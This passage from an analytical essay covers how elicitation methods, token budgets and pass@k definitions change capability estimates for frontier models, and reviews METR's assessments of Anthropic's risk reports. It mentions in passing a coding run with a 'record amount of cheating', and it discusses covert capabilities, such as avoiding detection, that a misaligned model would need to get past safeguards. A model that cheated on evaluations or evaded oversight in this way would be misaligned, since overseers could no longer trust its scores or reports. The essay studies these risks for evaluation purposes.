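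Outside testers sometimes find successes that no earlier evaluation had recorded. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, ran Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 tasks that required fixing vulnerabilities in real software. The model produced working code on 59.8% of tasks and secure code on only 19.0%. Those scores put it in the middle of the leaderboard, but it solved four tasks that no model had solved before.

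Treating the tasks solved by at least one earlier model as the ceiling would therefore have been wrong about up to 2% of the tasks, and an average score would not have revealed the error. The run had a record number of timeouts, so a longer time limit might have produced more successes. It also had a record amount of cheating, which is a reason to read the transcripts of the four new successes before counting them.

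A larger token budget can have the same effect without a new model. This happened on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, which no model could break into with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Under the protocol for its own elicitation experiments, the AI Security Institute has its researchers write up negative results as well as positive ones in a standard format, partly to avoid repeating work. Failed elicitation attempts tend to go unrecorded, so these write-ups would also help someone estimate selection bias.

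The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The low end of that range is close to the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first safety policy. If a company left techniques equivalent to a fivefold increase out of its evaluations, it could use up nearly the whole buffer before training a larger model.

### From tests to developers' own information

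METR's evaluations of two Anthropic models in 2026 relied on different evidence. In June, METR ran its own tests on Mythos 5, using 38 software tasks, but the results did not give an upper bound on the model's capability.

In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from what Anthropic told it and from what it knew about earlier models. It received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. METR supplemented this with its own tests. Anthropic gave it 10 business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. The tasks included an open-ended research project with a written report, and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

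Scores on 212 benchmarks can show whether a model follows its predecessors' trend or jumps above it, but they are less useful for finding an elicitation gap. If Anthropic used the same inadequate scaffold for several generations of models, the trend could look smooth while every score was too low. METR's own tests partially check for this, but 10 days is a short time to develop a better scaffold for long research tasks.

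Anthropic also had some influence over the published account. METR was not paid and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version for the system card.

Another reason to rely less on tests is that strong models solve nearly all the tasks in them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security researcher's blog, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, and Anthropic still rated that risk "low" but with less confidence than before. On a saturated test, the four candidate ceilings are all close to 100%, and combining methods better can't recover the missing information.

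According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Unlike a benchmark run with one scaffold, this estimate includes some of the gains from choosing among methods, because Anthropic's researchers can try several methods on a problem, discard bad results and step in when the model gets stuck. But it measures the model and skilled staff working together. It can't show how much the model would achieve alone, or how much more the staff could get from it with methods they haven't tried.

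Outsiders can check little of this evidence. METR had access to extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

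METR drew on the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When Anthropic then decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research either, Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate of the speed-up.

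### A safety conclusion that depends on limited capability

METR's October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's report shows how much can depend on a capability estimate. Anthropic had concluded that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

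Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR had for its November assessment, so they could not test the capability claims independently. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but redacted nothing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the basis of the conclusion matters. Suppose a reviewer gives a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe without being noticed and, if it could, a 20% chance that it would both try and get past the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.2%. If better elicitation raised the 1% to 10%, the risk would rise to 2%. Strong evidence of good alignment, but not weak evidence, could bring the risk back down by lowering the 20%.

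Anthropic accepts part of this concern. It lists among the limitations of its argument that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale. It had also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. Anthropic explains in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about how its models behave.

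These reviews didn't combine the models' results on covert capabilities into a single union or average. A covert attack requires several abilities, including avoiding detection, and a model may show them on different tests with different scaffolds. Adding up successes from separate tests could overstate the chance that the model uses all of these abilities successfully in one attempt, while testing only one scaffold could miss an ability.

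### One published score under four definitions

Fable 5's result on the coding benchmark FrontierCode suits a worked example because the number of runs is known. In each task, an agent receives a software repository and one issue to fix, then works alone. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 had a pass rate of 30.2% on the harder subset at the "xhigh" effort setting, averaged over five runs.

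The calculations below ignore sampling error and use 30.2% as the model's true average chance of success with this method. Three different patterns of success would produce that average.

| Pattern of success | One attempt | pass@5 | Reachable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 30.2% of tasks, never the rest | 30.2% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 90% chance on a fifth of tasks, 50% on another 24.4%, none on the rest | 30.2% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
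| 30.2% chance on every task | 30.2% | 83.4% | 100% |

The best single method scores at least 30.2%, since the method with that score is one of the candidates. To find out whether another method does better, an evaluator would need results for other effort settings and scaffolds on the same tasks, and new tasks on which to score the best one.

Suppose a second scaffold also averaged 30.2%. A perfect selector choosing between the two would score anywhere from 30.2%, if both had the same chance of success on every task, to 60.4%, if they never succeeded on the same tasks. Five runs per task would give only a rough idea of which scaffold is better on each one, so an estimate of the selector's score would need a correction for selection bias.

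The oracle union for one run of each scaffold also lies between 30.2% and 60.4%, but it can differ from the selector's score. If both scaffolds had a 30.2% chance on every task, the selector would score 30.2%, while the union would be 51.3%. For five runs of the original method alone, the union is pass@5. Anthropic could estimate it from its existing runs by counting the tasks that Fable 5 solved at least once.

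The reachable share could be anywhere from 30.2% to 100%. The number of tasks solved at least once, after a check for false successes, would give a better lower bound. Estimating how far the share exceeds that bound would take many more runs and other methods.

Ranking models by pass@5 instead of pass rate could change which one comes first. Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 14.5% on the same tasks, less than half of Fable 5's. If Opus 4.8 were equally likely to solve every task, its pass@5 would be 54.3%, well above Fable 5's 30.2% under the first pattern in the table. GPT-5.5, with a pass rate of 6.4%, could reach a pass@5 of at most 28.2%, so it would stay behind Fable 5 under any pattern. The number of successes out of five on each task would show which of the two Claude models is ahead when a user can make several attempts.
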